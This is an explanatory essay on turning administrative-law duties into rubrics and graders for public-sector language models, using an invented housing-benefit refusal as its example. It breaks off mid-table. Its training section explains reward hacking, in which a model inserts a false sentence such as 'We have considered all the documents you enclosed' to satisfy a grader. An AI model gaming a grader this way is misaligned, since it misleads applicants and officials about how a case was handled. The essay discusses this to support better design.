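# Administrative Law Duties as Specifications for Public Sector Language Models

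## The legal duties and how language models are trained

Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers. When a municipality refuses a housing benefit or an immigration service turns down a permit, administrative law determines how the authority must prepare the decision, what the decision letter must contain and how the recipient can challenge it. Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many authorities now use them to draft these letters, summarise the case files and answer questions from the public, and administrative law still binds the authorities when they do.

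Developers steer these models with a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave, which they use to train, instruct or test it. Administrative law seems a ready source for one because it already sets requirements for official conduct, and courts have applied them to real letters for decades. Judging how far four of its central duties can serve this purpose requires some knowledge of both law and machine learning.

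### The four duties

All four duties apply most strongly to decisions. A decision is an act by which a public authority settles a person's rights or duties in a particular case, and which can be challenged. Københavns Kommune's *Begrundelseskrav* (2021), a guide for caseworkers in Copenhagen, describes a decision as, roughly, a determination that binds the citizen or the municipality. It excludes practical tasks and choices about how to handle a case. A letter refusing a benefit is therefore a decision, unlike a letter asking for a missing payslip. The Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* makes a similar distinction and expressly includes the rejection of an application as a decision.

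The duty to give reasons requires an authority to state the facts, rules and reasoning that support its decision. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016) makes this duty part of a right to good administration. Section 3:46 of the Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* requires "proper reasons", and section 3:47 requires the authority to state them when it notifies the person of the decision, with the statutory basis if possible. Section 3:48 lets the authority omit the reasons if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, but it must provide them if an interested party asks.

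Danish law specifies what the reasons for a decision must contain. The Public Administration Act, in the consolidated text of Justitsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse af forvaltningsloven* (2014), covers every part of the public administration. Its section 24, as the legal publisher Schultz summarises it, requires the relevant legal rules, the main considerations behind the decision and a description of the relevant facts. Danish institutions had turned these requirements into everyday instructions and checklists well before anyone thought of using a checklist to score a machine. The national social appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, publishes what it calls a recipe for writing a decision, which covers the heading, the result, the reasons, the citizen's own views and the appeal notice, and ends with a checklist. University of Copenhagen's *Get an explanation* promises students an explanation, the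 rules and information on how to appeal.

The Copenhagen guide gives the purpose of reasons as a greater guarantee that decisions are correct and rest on objective and sufficient grounds. On that view, having to write the reasons down disciplines the decision-maker. Reasons also allow the recipient, and later a court, to check the decision. The guarantee is harder to provide when a language model writes the reasons, because the model can produce fluent reasons for an outcome that nobody reached by reasoning.

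The duty of proper care requires an authority to gather the relevant facts, hear the person and weigh the interests before it decides. Section 3:2 of the Dutch Act, which the official gazette printed under the heading of care and the weighing of interests (Staatsblad, 1992), requires the authority, when preparing a decision, to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and of the interests to be weighed. Section 3:4 requires the authority to weigh those interests and forbids adverse consequences that are disproportionate to the purpose of the decision.

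The laws differ more on the right to be heard than their shared vocabulary suggests. The European Union's Charter gives everyone a right to be heard before any individual measure that would affect them adversely. Section 4:7 of the Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* is much narrower. It requires a hearing before an application is refused only if the refusal rests on information about the applicant that differs from what the applicant supplied, with exceptions for urgency and other reasons. The criterion "the applicant was heard" would therefore be about right for an EU agency but too strict for many Dutch cases.

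*General Administrative Law Act (Awb)*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, calls failure to investigate a decisive fact the most common successful ground of challenge. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count of judgments, but it is plausible because what counts as "necessary" under section 3:2 depends on the file.

Equal treatment means that the authority treats like cases alike, and different cases differently to the extent that they differ. Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution guarantees everyone in the Netherlands equal treatment in equal circumstances, and Article 20 of the EU Charter declares everyone equal before the law. Neither article specifies which differences justify different treatment. A single letter almost never reveals a breach of this duty, so anyone testing a model for breaches has to compare letters.

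Legal certainty means that people can know in advance what the rules are and how they will be applied, and can rely on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats it as a general principle of law, and in *Duff* (1996) the court said that it requires clear and precise rules and aims to keep legal relationships foreseeable. The Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* codifies parts of the principle. A decision has no effect until the authority has notified it (section 3:40), and a subsidy cap announced late generally does not affect applications already filed (section 4:27). Much of the rest is unwritten, but Law & More notes that the unwritten principles of Dutch administrative law bind authorities just as the written ones do. Legal certainty also gives rise to legitimate expectations, which are legally protected reliance on something the authority said or regularly did, and a chatbot's answer might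 count as something the authority said.

Even the written law changes. In June 2026 the Dutch interior minister told parliament that a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act needed revision on important points, and that the government would introduce it in stages so that the organisations that carry out the law could cope (Heerma, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*). A specification that copies statutory wording should therefore give the date of that wording.

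### Differences between legal systems, and what follows a breach

English common law has no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Doody* (1993), but held that fairness required giving reasons to a prisoner serving a life sentence. Statutes impose the duty in many fields, so the lack of a general duty matters less in practice than the doctrine suggests, but an English authority must still determine whether the duty applies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to briefly state their grounds when they deny a written application, unless the denial is self-explanatory. It also requires courts to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts have derived much of what Europeans would call proper care and equal treatment from this standard. State and city agencies are mostly subject to state law instead.

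Article 41 of the EU Charter applies to the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union. Its wording does not cover a municipality that refuses a purely national benefit, although national authorities have similar duties under general principles when they apply EU law. A specification for a municipality should therefore start from the national statute.

A person who thinks an authority has broken one of these duties can often ask it to reconsider (an "objection" in Dutch law) and can then go to court. In judicial review, a court examines whether the authority acted lawfully, usually without deciding the case afresh. If the court finds a breach, it typically annuls the decision and sends the matter back to the authority, which may reach the same outcome with better reasons. Dutch courts can also annul a decision but leave its legal effects in place.

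A defect in a decision does not always have legal consequences. A Dutch court can disregard a defect if it plausibly harmed no interested party. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error. American courts consider whether an error was prejudicial, and Danish courts consider whether a defect was material. The same missing sentence can therefore lead a court to overturn one decision but not another, depending on what the authority would have decided without the mistake, which a checklist applied only to the letter cannot show.

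### What public sector models produce

The duties do not weigh equally on everything a model writes. The table uses a housing benefit office as its example.

| Kind of output | Example | Duties engaged |
|---|---|---|
| General information | A website chatbot gives the application deadline | Legal certainty; proper care over accuracy; equal treatment, if answers vary with who asks |
| Individual advice | The chatbot tells an applicant that a late form will still count | Legal certainty, especially legitimate expectation; proper care; equal treatment |
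| File summary | A caseworker receives two pages on a long file | Proper care; indirectly, the duty to give reasons and equal treatment |
| Draft letter | A request for documents, or a refusal for an official to sign | Proper care; all four duties if the letter will carry a decision |
| Decision | The award or refusal that the authority sends | All four duties |

The upper rows have a basis in the Dutch statute. Section 3:1, in the 1992 text in the Staatsblad, extends the rules on care and the weighing of interests, but not the rules on reasons, to acts other than decisions, as far as the nature of the act allows. A chatbot must therefore take care when it answers a question about a deadline, but it need not give reasons for its answer.

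File summaries are the easiest to underrate, because the citizen never sees them. Suppose a summary omits a medical letter that the authority holds. The official who decides has not read the letter and writes reasons that leave it out. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) counts this as automated decision-making, which it defines to include systems that produce information for a person's decision as well as systems that produce the decision itself. The paper takes its approach from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. If that is right, a grader that sees only the final decision letter misses the earlier stages of the process. Decisions made without human involvement fall under further rules of data protection law, which matter when such cases reach a court.

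*Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, counted 81 applications of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) in Dutch government. The researchers searched public sources and the national algorithm register and ran a survey between February and June 2025. Of the 81 applications, 37 were in regular use and 29 were experiments. Officials were the intended users of 63 applications, and citizens were the intended users of 14. The largest group by task was general assistants for office work, with 24 applications. Another 18 looked up and analysed information, and 11 handled contact with citizens.

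That list has no category called "drafting decisions", but this does not show that the problem is still remote. Hoekstra and colleagues say they cannot establish how representative their collection is, and they left out officials' individual use of such tools. A caseworker's use of a general assistant to draft a refusal is counted as general office work, or not counted at all if the caseworker uses a private account.

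Authorities disagree about how much similar applications affect people. The municipality of Goes registered its website chatbot in the residual class of "other algorithms", while Montferland put a similar one in the class for algorithms that have direct legal effects or influence how government classifies people. Hoekstra and colleagues could not determine the risk class of 42 of the 81 applications.

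*Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, the Dutch government-wide guidance of April 2025, states that public bodies can use generative AI to support decision-making but not to make decisions directly, partly because nobody can trace how the model arrived at its output. It lists the General Administrative Law Act among the laws that apply to these systems. It also says citizens should know how to object to decisions that result directly or indirectly from their use, and advises authorities to keep the prompts and outputs available for inspection. The guidance is not binding, and it does not say how much work an official must do on a draft for the model's contribution to count as support, so an official who signs forty drafts in an afternoon is presumably still within the guidance.

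### The case of Ms Berg

An invented case can illustrate each stage of the problem. Ms Berg applies for a housing benefit 12 days late and encloses a hospital discharge letter. The rule sets a deadline but excuses lateness for "good cause". The authority's language model drafts a refusal that mentions only the deadline.

The draft doesn't show that anyone considered the question that decides the case, which is whether Ms Berg's illness was good cause for the 12-day delay. Every sentence in the draft may still be true, and she did miss the deadline. The refusal may even be the right outcome, since a discharge letter can record a single night in hospital months earlier.

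That omission bears on all four duties. The reasons leave out the exception and the fact that might trigger it. Proper care is in question because the letter was in the file, but nothing shows that anyone weighed it or asked her about the dates of her stay. Section 4:7 of the Dutch Act probably would not entitle her to a hearing, because the draft does not rely on anything that contradicts what she submitted, so her complaint would have to rest on sections 3:2 and 3:46. If the office has excused other applicants who came out of hospital, equal treatment requires it to excuse her too or explain the difference. Legal certainty is also at issue if nobody can tell in advance what "good cause" covers, or if the office once told her that illness would count.

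### How developers tune a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue almost any document, including a poor refusal letter, and its training text probably contained many of those. Developers next tune the model towards the outputs they want, often starting with worked examples for it to imitate. After that, they need a signal that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones.

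One signal is the preference comparison, a judgment that one of two outputs is better. For example, a lawyer compares the draft refusal to Ms Berg with a second draft that discusses the discharge letter, and picks the second. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a separate program, the reward model, which scores any new output by predicting how well people would like it. This score is called the reward, and training adjusts the language model to increase it.

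In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts in answer to the same request, and each draft receives a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make drafts like those that scored well more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this over many requests. The model never needs a statement of what made a draft good.

That is convenient, but it is a weakness for legal purposes. The lawyer's choice does not record whether the second draft was preferred because it dealt with the hospital letter, because it was longer or because it sounded kinder. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices, and if careful letters also tend to be long, it may reward length.

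A rubric is a list of criteria, set in advance and usually weighted, that developers use to score an output. Each criterion is one requirement that the output can meet or fail. For Ms Berg's letter, the criteria might be that the draft names the rule on deadlines, addresses the circumstances she put forward, and tells her how to appeal. People can do the scoring, but training needs far more scores than they can supply, so developers usually use a language model, called a grader. (Such models are often called "judges" in the technical literature, but that word is better kept for people in courts.) The grader reads the draft and the rubric, and often the file too, and returns a verdict on each criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

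When criteria are weighted, a response can score well overall despite failing an important one. Suppose the draft refusal, which names the deadline correctly, is also polite and clear and ends with a faultless appeal notice. It could lose points for ignoring the discharge letter and still receive a respectable total. Developers can prevent this by making a criterion a gate, which means that meeting other criteria cannot make up for failing it.

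Training on any reward can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the grader accepts the sentence "We have considered all the documents you enclosed" as proof that the draft deals with the applicant's circumstances. Training will then favour drafts with that sentence, whether or not they discuss the documents. The result is arguably worse than the original refusal, which made no false statement about how the authority handled the case.

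A written constitution is a more general set of principles, in ordinary language, that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises and rewrites its own outputs using such principles. A model then compares pairs of outputs by the same principles, replacing many comparisons that people would otherwise make. A legal duty could go into a constitution nearly word for word, though the model would have to interpret any ambiguous wording.

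Few authorities can do any of this training themselves. Most of the applications that Hoekstra and colleagues found were bought from suppliers, and at least 44 of the 81 ran on underlying models from American companies. An authority that buys an application can put a specification into the model's standing instructions, or use it to test drafts before signing a contract and after each update. Training the model on the specification falls to the supplier, or to a public body that adapts an open model, the kind that *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI* prefers where security allows. The same criteria can serve for all of these uses, but a badly worded criterion in a test produces a misleading score, which somebody may notice, while in training it changes the letters the model writes.

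## Turning a legal duty into checkable criteria

The Dutch *General Administrative Law Act* requires "proper reasons", but a grader given only this phrase must guess what to look for in the letter to Ms Berg. One grader might accept a correct reference to the deadline, while another might insist on some mention of the hospital. Before anyone can train or test a model on the duty, somebody has to break it into requirements that a letter can meet or fail, and this involves legal choices even when a software engineer makes them.

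### From the sources to a criterion

The drafter starts by choosing sources. The statute takes priority, but its wording is usually too general to score a model's output against, so the drafter also needs court judgments that applied it, the findings of an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies) and the guidance that the authority gives its caseworkers. A court's ruling counts for more than an ombudsman's finding, which is usually only a recommendation, and internal guidance can be wrong. Guidance is also the easiest source to turn into criteria, because it already consists of instructions. A drafter who relies on it without checking the case law will get a model that reproduces the authority's existing practices, including any unlawful ones.

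The drafter then splits the duty into elements small enough for separate verdicts. "The letter is properly reasoned and considers the applicant's circumstances" is a poor criterion, because a letter can do one without the other and the grader would have to decide which half counts. The drafter also decides whether each element is a gate, which every letter must pass, or a matter of degree, such as the fullness of an explanation. The legal basis should be a gate, because a clear layout can't make up for a missing one. Courts sometimes overlook a defect that harmed nobody, but the gate should still apply to every letter because the drafter can't know in advance which defects will be harmless.

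Each criterion also needs a note of the evidence the grader must see, since many defects can't be detected from the letter alone. Finally, the drafter records the provision or judgment behind the criterion and its date, so that a lawyer can dispute the criterion later and people can tell which criteria to revisit when the law changes.

Ms Berg's case, which depends on the exception for "good cause", is an example. Suppose the office's guidance accepts illness as good cause if the illness kept the person from applying and they applied soon after recovering.

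| Element | Criterion | Gate or degree | Evidence the grader needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and exception | The draft states the deadline and the exception for good cause | Gate | Draft; benefit rule | Benefit rule; section 3:46 |
| Circumstance put forward | The draft mentions the hospital stay | Gate | Draft; application and enclosures | Sections 3:2 and 3:46 |
| Timing | The draft compares the dates of the stay with the deadline, or the model tells the official that the dates are missing | Gate | Discharge letter; date of application | Section 3:2; guidance |
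| Effect | The draft explains why the illness did or did not prevent a timely application | Degree | Draft; medical information on file | Section 3:46; guidance |
| Result | The draft follows the guidance or case law where these settle the case; otherwise the model refers the question to the official | Gate | Guidance; earlier rulings | Benefit rule |

The original draft fails the first criterion because it mentions only the deadline. A grader could tell this from the letter and the benefit rule, but it would need the file to know there was a hospital stay to mention.

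The last row is awkward because a grader can check that the draft "correctly decides whether there was good cause" only when the grader has the correct answer. The guidance provides one in a clear case, such as if Ms Berg was in hospital from before the deadline until the day before she applied. If she spent two nights there and then felt weak for a week, the guidance doesn't settle the question, and the criteria can check only that the draft addresses it and that an official answers it. A draft could pass every other row and still refuse someone whom the office should have excused.

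### The case for using law

Public bodies could take their criteria from law or from other sources, such as a supplier's general principles about helpfulness and honesty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for law. Alignment covers both deciding how an AI system should act and getting it to act that way. The paper divides legal alignment into three approaches: using the content of legal rules as the target, using methods of legal interpretation to guide a system's reasoning, and using legal structures, such as an agent's duties to a client, as models for designing AI systems. Turning a duty into criteria belongs mainly to the first approach, although the drafter soon needs interpretation as well.

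Their main argument is about legitimacy. Companies write most specifications for AI systems with little public input, whereas in a democracy law comes from institutions that people can observe, influence and replace. This argument is stronger for a benefits office than for a private chatbot, because the legislature has already decided how the office must treat applicants. A supplier has no authority to override that decision with its own view of how cautious or generous to be.

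Kolt and colleagues also point to the detail of law. Courts test rules in actual disputes, and their rulings accumulate, while developers' specifications have traditionally been short and offered few concrete applications. Law has methods for resolving conflicts between interests, such as proportionality tests. It also changes through established procedures, so the target of alignment stays up to date. However, the criteria must be updated separately when the law changes. A model trained on last year's benefit rule will keep applying it until someone changes its training or instructions, so the survey calls for regular updates to the legal material and the tests.

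Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a lower bound on good conduct, "necessary, but not sufficient", because law leaves many questions of value open. A refusal can satisfy every legal duty and still be cold or needlessly hard to read. An office can add criteria for tone and plain language alongside the legal requirements.

The survey also considers whether law might be too strict a target. Legislators often write rules for people, expecting imperfect enforcement and some common sense. Its example is an autonomous car that obeys the speed limit even in a medical emergency. A benefits office may have a milder version of this problem if its caseworkers have always excused applicants who were a day late. A model that enforces the deadline every time would follow the text more closely than the caseworkers did, and some applicants would be worse off.

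Another danger is a legal form of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues propose training systems in accepted legal reasoning and having testers search for cases that the standard tests miss. This is largely a research programme, and they describe the evaluation of legal alignment as still "nascent". The argument from legitimacy is a convincing reason to draw the criteria from law, but it doesn't establish how well checkable criteria can preserve the meaning of a legal text.

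### A Danish constitution for a language model

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, are more optimistic about the conversion. They propose a written constitution for a Danish "sovereign" model, meaning an open model that a country develops for its own use. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them in repeated rounds. The first draft would build on Danish values, professional norms and law, with applicable law as the minimum. They write that Danish and Nordic legal concepts such as legality, proportionality and the right to reasons "translate naturally into constitutional provisions".

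That is plausible if a provision only has to express a principle. "Give reasons for decisions" is easy to write, and any current model can make some sense of it. But the proposal doesn't draft the provisions, and problems arise when a grader has to decide whether a particular letter complies with one. Legality comes closest to a checkable criterion, since a grader can look up whether the cited rule exists and covers the case. A provision telling the model to "act proportionately" only repeats the name of the principle, so all of the weighing remains to be done.

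Another part of the proposal is more useful to a drafter. Beltoft and colleagues want every statement in the constitution to be traceable to a source that justifies it. They criticise Anthropic's current constitution for Claude because it relies on its own ethical arguments, whereas the 2023 version drew on outside documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The source column in the table above applies the same requirement to a rubric.

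They also propose labelling each provision:

- **Settled**: deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a material objection.
- **Contested**: disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides groups rather than individuals. The constitution then records a primary wording and one or more minority wordings, all with equal standing.
- **Underdetermined**: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until someone interprets or uses it. Conflicts between the laws of different countries are the main example.

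In the Berg rubric, the requirement to mention the exception is settled, and how ill an applicant must be is underdetermined. The "contested" label needs some adjustment for legal duties. Under the Danish proposal, a provision is contested if groups of citizens continue to disagree about it, but a binding court ruling determines the law even if they still disagree. In a specification for a benefits office, the label would fit better where courts have ruled differently on the same point, or where the authority and the ombudsman disagree and no court has decided.

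When a provision is contested, a model could present several positions, default to the primary wording, or abstain and defer to a person. Beltoft and colleagues consider abstaining often right for high-stakes public services. Presenting several positions probably would not work in a decision letter, because Ms Berg needs to know whether she will receive the benefit.

The researchers simulated the proposed drafting process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers whom the researchers assumed to be honest. Over 100 rounds, citizens proposed provisions, each with a hidden label of harmful or harmless, and honest committee members recognised harm 85% of the time. The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% of citizens acting in bad faith by pushing harmful provisions,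 or up to 80% if the bad actors instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. These results depend on probabilities that the researchers chose, and they are not evidence about models. The simulated voters never interpret any wording, and the researchers leave training a model on such a constitution to future work.

### Rules and open standards

Lawyers call "within 28 days" a rule because applying it takes little more than counting days, and "good cause" a standard because it requires judgment in each case. Legislators use standards partly because they can't list in advance every good reason for missing a deadline. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) describes the trade-off in open wording, which lets law adapt to new circumstances and preserves discretion, but makes duties harder to understand and gives officials more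 room for selective enforcement. The paper also examines two large public discussions and finds that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, although people often suppose that vagueness helps them agree on a text.

A rubric that replaces an open standard such as "good cause" with a fixed definition can exclude people the legislature's words could include. Suppose the rubric defines good cause for missing a deadline as a hospital stay of at least three nights that includes the deadline. This definition is tempting because it would give very consistent verdicts, but it would exclude a man who spent the final week at his dying mother's bedside. The drafter would in effect have amended the benefit rule for everyone whose letter the model writes, without any power to do so.

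Decided examples can guide the model while leaving the standard open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that constitutional AI doesn't resolve the vagueness of its principles. Rules of interpretation help only so far because, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out, they are also general language that someone must interpret. The paper therefore proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions in a varied set of cases. For "good cause", the office could attach a dozen past cases of lateness with their outcomes and reasons. The selection matters because if every excused applicant in the set had been in hospital, a model might infer that only hospital stays count.

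Yes-or-no grading creates a further difficulty with standards. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Newsom, who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Asking the model this way assumes that there is one correct answer, whereas a judge would ordinarily compare several plausible meanings and justify choosing one. A grader that answers "no" to "Was there good cause?" likewise hides the choice between meanings of "good cause". The grader would be more informative if it could also report that the verdict depends on which meaning is used.

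The drafter can measure how open to interpretation a criterion is before using it. Dong and colleagues ask raters whether a text permits each of a set of concrete cases and whether it prohibits it, then combine the two answers into a judgment between 0 and 1. If *x* is the average judgment across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). Suppose ten caseworkers consider a two-night hospital stay, and eight would excuse the delay. Then *x* is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.64. It would be 1 if they split evenly and 0 if they all agreed. The text's score is the average disagreement over all the cases, and it is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other wordings tested on the same cases with the same raters.

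The researchers also tried the measure with simulated raters. The scores correlated with human disagreement about university speech policies, the only field where they compared the two. They then tested texts they had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were when applied. The measure distinguished the texts that produced disagreement from those that did not, but a model asked to rate ambiguity directly could not. Asking a model whether a criterion is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing the criterion on cases.

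### How much wording changes the verdicts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both ways of reducing disagreement: telling the interpreters how to read a rule, and rewriting the rule. The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules beginning "Your response must". They then asked models whether a chatbot's response complied with a given rule, using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

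They measured disagreement by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out answers are. If *p* is the share of interpreters answering "yes", the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. On a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The first panel consisted of five open models from three developers. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. The panel split most often, in 94% of scenarios, on a rule that the response must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the rule leaves it unclear whether a response about a recipe complies by not raising the subject. Criteria for decision letters can have the same flaw. For example, "The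 letter addresses the applicant's illness" needs a condition for applicants who never mentioned an illness.

He and colleagues then gave the panel of models instructions for reading the five rules with the most disagreement. They adapted twelve such instructions from the principles that American courts use to interpret statutes. One was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another to follow the purpose of the rule, and another not to extend the rule to matters it doesn't cover. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 scenarios.

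| What the response must do | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

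Instructions usually reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. A few increased it slightly, though the increases are small enough that they may be noise. Even the most helpful instructions left much disagreement, and some instructions created disagreement in cases where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions was beneficial on a measure that weighs the disagreement removed against the disagreement created.

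Leaving out the instruction also affects the result, because the models tended by default to read rules broadly, though less so for some rules than others. A public authority should therefore choose the reading method deliberately, not merely pick the one with the lowest entropy. If the courts in its country read exceptions in benefit law generously, a grader that reads them narrowly is wrong, even if it is consistent.

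For the second approach, rewriting the rules, He and colleagues used a different panel, in which a single model stood in for twelve interpreters by applying each rule under all twelve reading instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for those that reduced disagreement. In one version they repeatedly prompted the smaller model with difficult examples. In the other they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original text. Seven people then judged whether the new wording preserved the meaning.

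The best revisions reduced disagreement dramatically on the same 5,000 scenarios:

| Subject of the rule | Original entropy | Revised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

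These reductions, of 72% to 95%, are much larger than those from the reading instructions, but the two experiments used different rules and panels, so they don't establish that rewriting works better. The experiments show that a few words can determine whether a grader gives a stable signal.

### When interpreters agree on the wrong reading

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent, and their own revisions show why this matters. In three of the five cases, the revision changed a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. The original rule on torture required the response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule requires only that the response not "promote or condone" it. A response that never mentions torture arguably fails the original rule but plainly passes the revised one. The rule on privacy changed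 in the same way, from respecting people's rights to not infringing them, and so did the rule on freedom of thought.

Most of the seven people who checked the revisions thought the new wording largely preserved the meaning, although the torture rule received the lowest average score of the five. A lawyer would probably be more concerned about changes in meaning. Suppose a similar process turned "The draft must address the circumstances that the applicant put forward" into "The draft must not misstate the applicant's circumstances". Graders would agree far more often on whether a draft met the new criterion, because it is easier to check. But the original refusal to Ms Berg would pass, since it does not mention her circumstances.

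The prompted version produced worse failures. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the original rule didn't require one. For four of the five rules, most checkers did not accept that the prompted revision kept the original meaning.

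A panel built from a single model can also make a rule seem clearer than it is. The five different models' readings varied most on the equality rule. But when He and colleagues applied the twelve reading instructions to one of those models alone, that rule was among the most stable. Its entropy was no more than 0.03, meaning the model's readings agreed almost completely.

Agreement among graders is therefore useful only alongside a test of correctness. Before replacing a criterion, the drafter can apply both the old and new wordings to letters that courts have already reviewed. If a court annulled a refusal because it ignored a medical document, and the new wording lets that refusal pass, the drafter should reject the new wording even if every grader agrees on it. The test also needs letters that courts upheld, because otherwise a criterion that fails every letter would match every judgment.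 The test can't remove all discretion, and people who rank outputs by several principles at once must still decide which principle prevails.

### Formal specification languages

These problems with natural language might be a reason to write the criteria in a formal language, a mathematical notation in which each expression has exactly one meaning. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) compares natural and formal languages for laws that conventional software enforces. Its example is an EU rule that limits professional drivers to nine hours of driving a day but allows up to ten hours no more than twice a week.

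The paper expresses this rule in two lines of Gallina, a language used with software that checks mathematical proofs. The input is a list of a week's daily driving times, and the output is "true" if no entry exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine. Those lines depend on further definitions, including one for a valid weekly list, which reveals a gap in the rule. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday but measures "daily" driving from one rest period to the next, so a period of driving that begins on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning could belong to either week.

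Suppose a driver drives for ten hours on Tuesday, ten on Thursday, and ten more across Sunday night. The last period is an illegal third extension if it counts toward the first week, but it may be lawful if it counts toward the second. The legislature didn't specify which week applies, so a programmer has to decide, and may do so without telling anyone.

Guintchev and colleagues qualitatively assess natural language and formal specifications against five legal principles: legality, legal certainty, the prohibition of arbitrariness, the duty to give reasons, and clarity. Natural language fits established ways of making law, and citizens can read it, but it leaves programmers to choose between interpretations without justifying the choice. A formal specification removes that ambiguity and gives the same output for the same input. Experts can also prove mathematically that a program meets the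 specification. However, few citizens or officials could read it, which weakens legal certainty and clarity.

Neither code nor natural language solves the problem of giving reasons. A program produces a result but no justification for it. An authority can write a justification in natural language, but it may have little connection with how the software reached the result. Fluent letters from language models raise the same concern.

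The comparison excludes discretionary powers and AI, so it doesn't cover "good cause". The office can still use ordinary code to calculate that Ms Berg applied 12 days late, which code can do more reliably than a grader, and use natural-language criteria for the exception. Guintchev and colleagues didn't examine such combinations, though Kolt and colleagues list hybrid systems among the possible technical methods. Even the calculation requires a legal choice between the date of posting and the date of receipt. A proof can confirm that the code applies the chosen date correctly, but the drafter needs a legal source for that choice.

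## Specifying the duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons seems the easiest of the four duties to turn into a rubric, because it produces a text that a grader can read. A grader can check the letter to Ms Berg for a legal basis or an appeal notice far more easily than it can determine whether anyone weighed her interests. But a letter can contain everything the law requires without giving the authority's actual reasons for refusing her.

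### What reasons are for

Reasons serve several purposes, and a criterion that helps with one may not help with another. Ms Berg needs to understand why the office refused her and to judge whether an objection is worth the effort. If the letter explains that illness counts only when it kept the applicant from applying, and that her hospital stay ended weeks before the deadline, she knows to send evidence that she was still ill when the deadline passed. A letter stating only that she applied too late would leave her to guess what evidence to send.

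A court reviewing the refusal must be able to see which rule the authority applied, which facts it found and how it connected the two. A friendly explanation that Ms Berg follows easily might be too thin for this, and a string of section numbers might be useless to her even if it helps the court.

Writing the reasons can also change the decision. An official who has to explain why a discharge letter does not show good cause may realize while writing that it does. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri note that judges may change their position when writing an opinion forces them to reread a statute they had only half understood. They argue that the better an automatic writing tool becomes, the more likely it is to obscure such doubts with text that supports the first impression. This reconsideration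 happens before the decision letter is finished, so no criterion applied to the letter can measure whether it occurred.

### A rubric for the letter to Ms Berg

Suppose the deadline was 1 March, Ms Berg applied on 13 March, and the discharge letter records a stay from 3 to 5 February. A rubric for the reasons could look like this:

| Element | Criterion | Gate or degree | Can a reader check it from the letter alone? |
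|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The letter names the provisions on the deadline and on good cause | Gate | Only that it names them; whether they are the right ones depends on the benefit rule |
| Decisive facts | The letter gives the deadline, the date of the application and the dates of the stay | Gate | Only that it gives them; their accuracy depends on the file |
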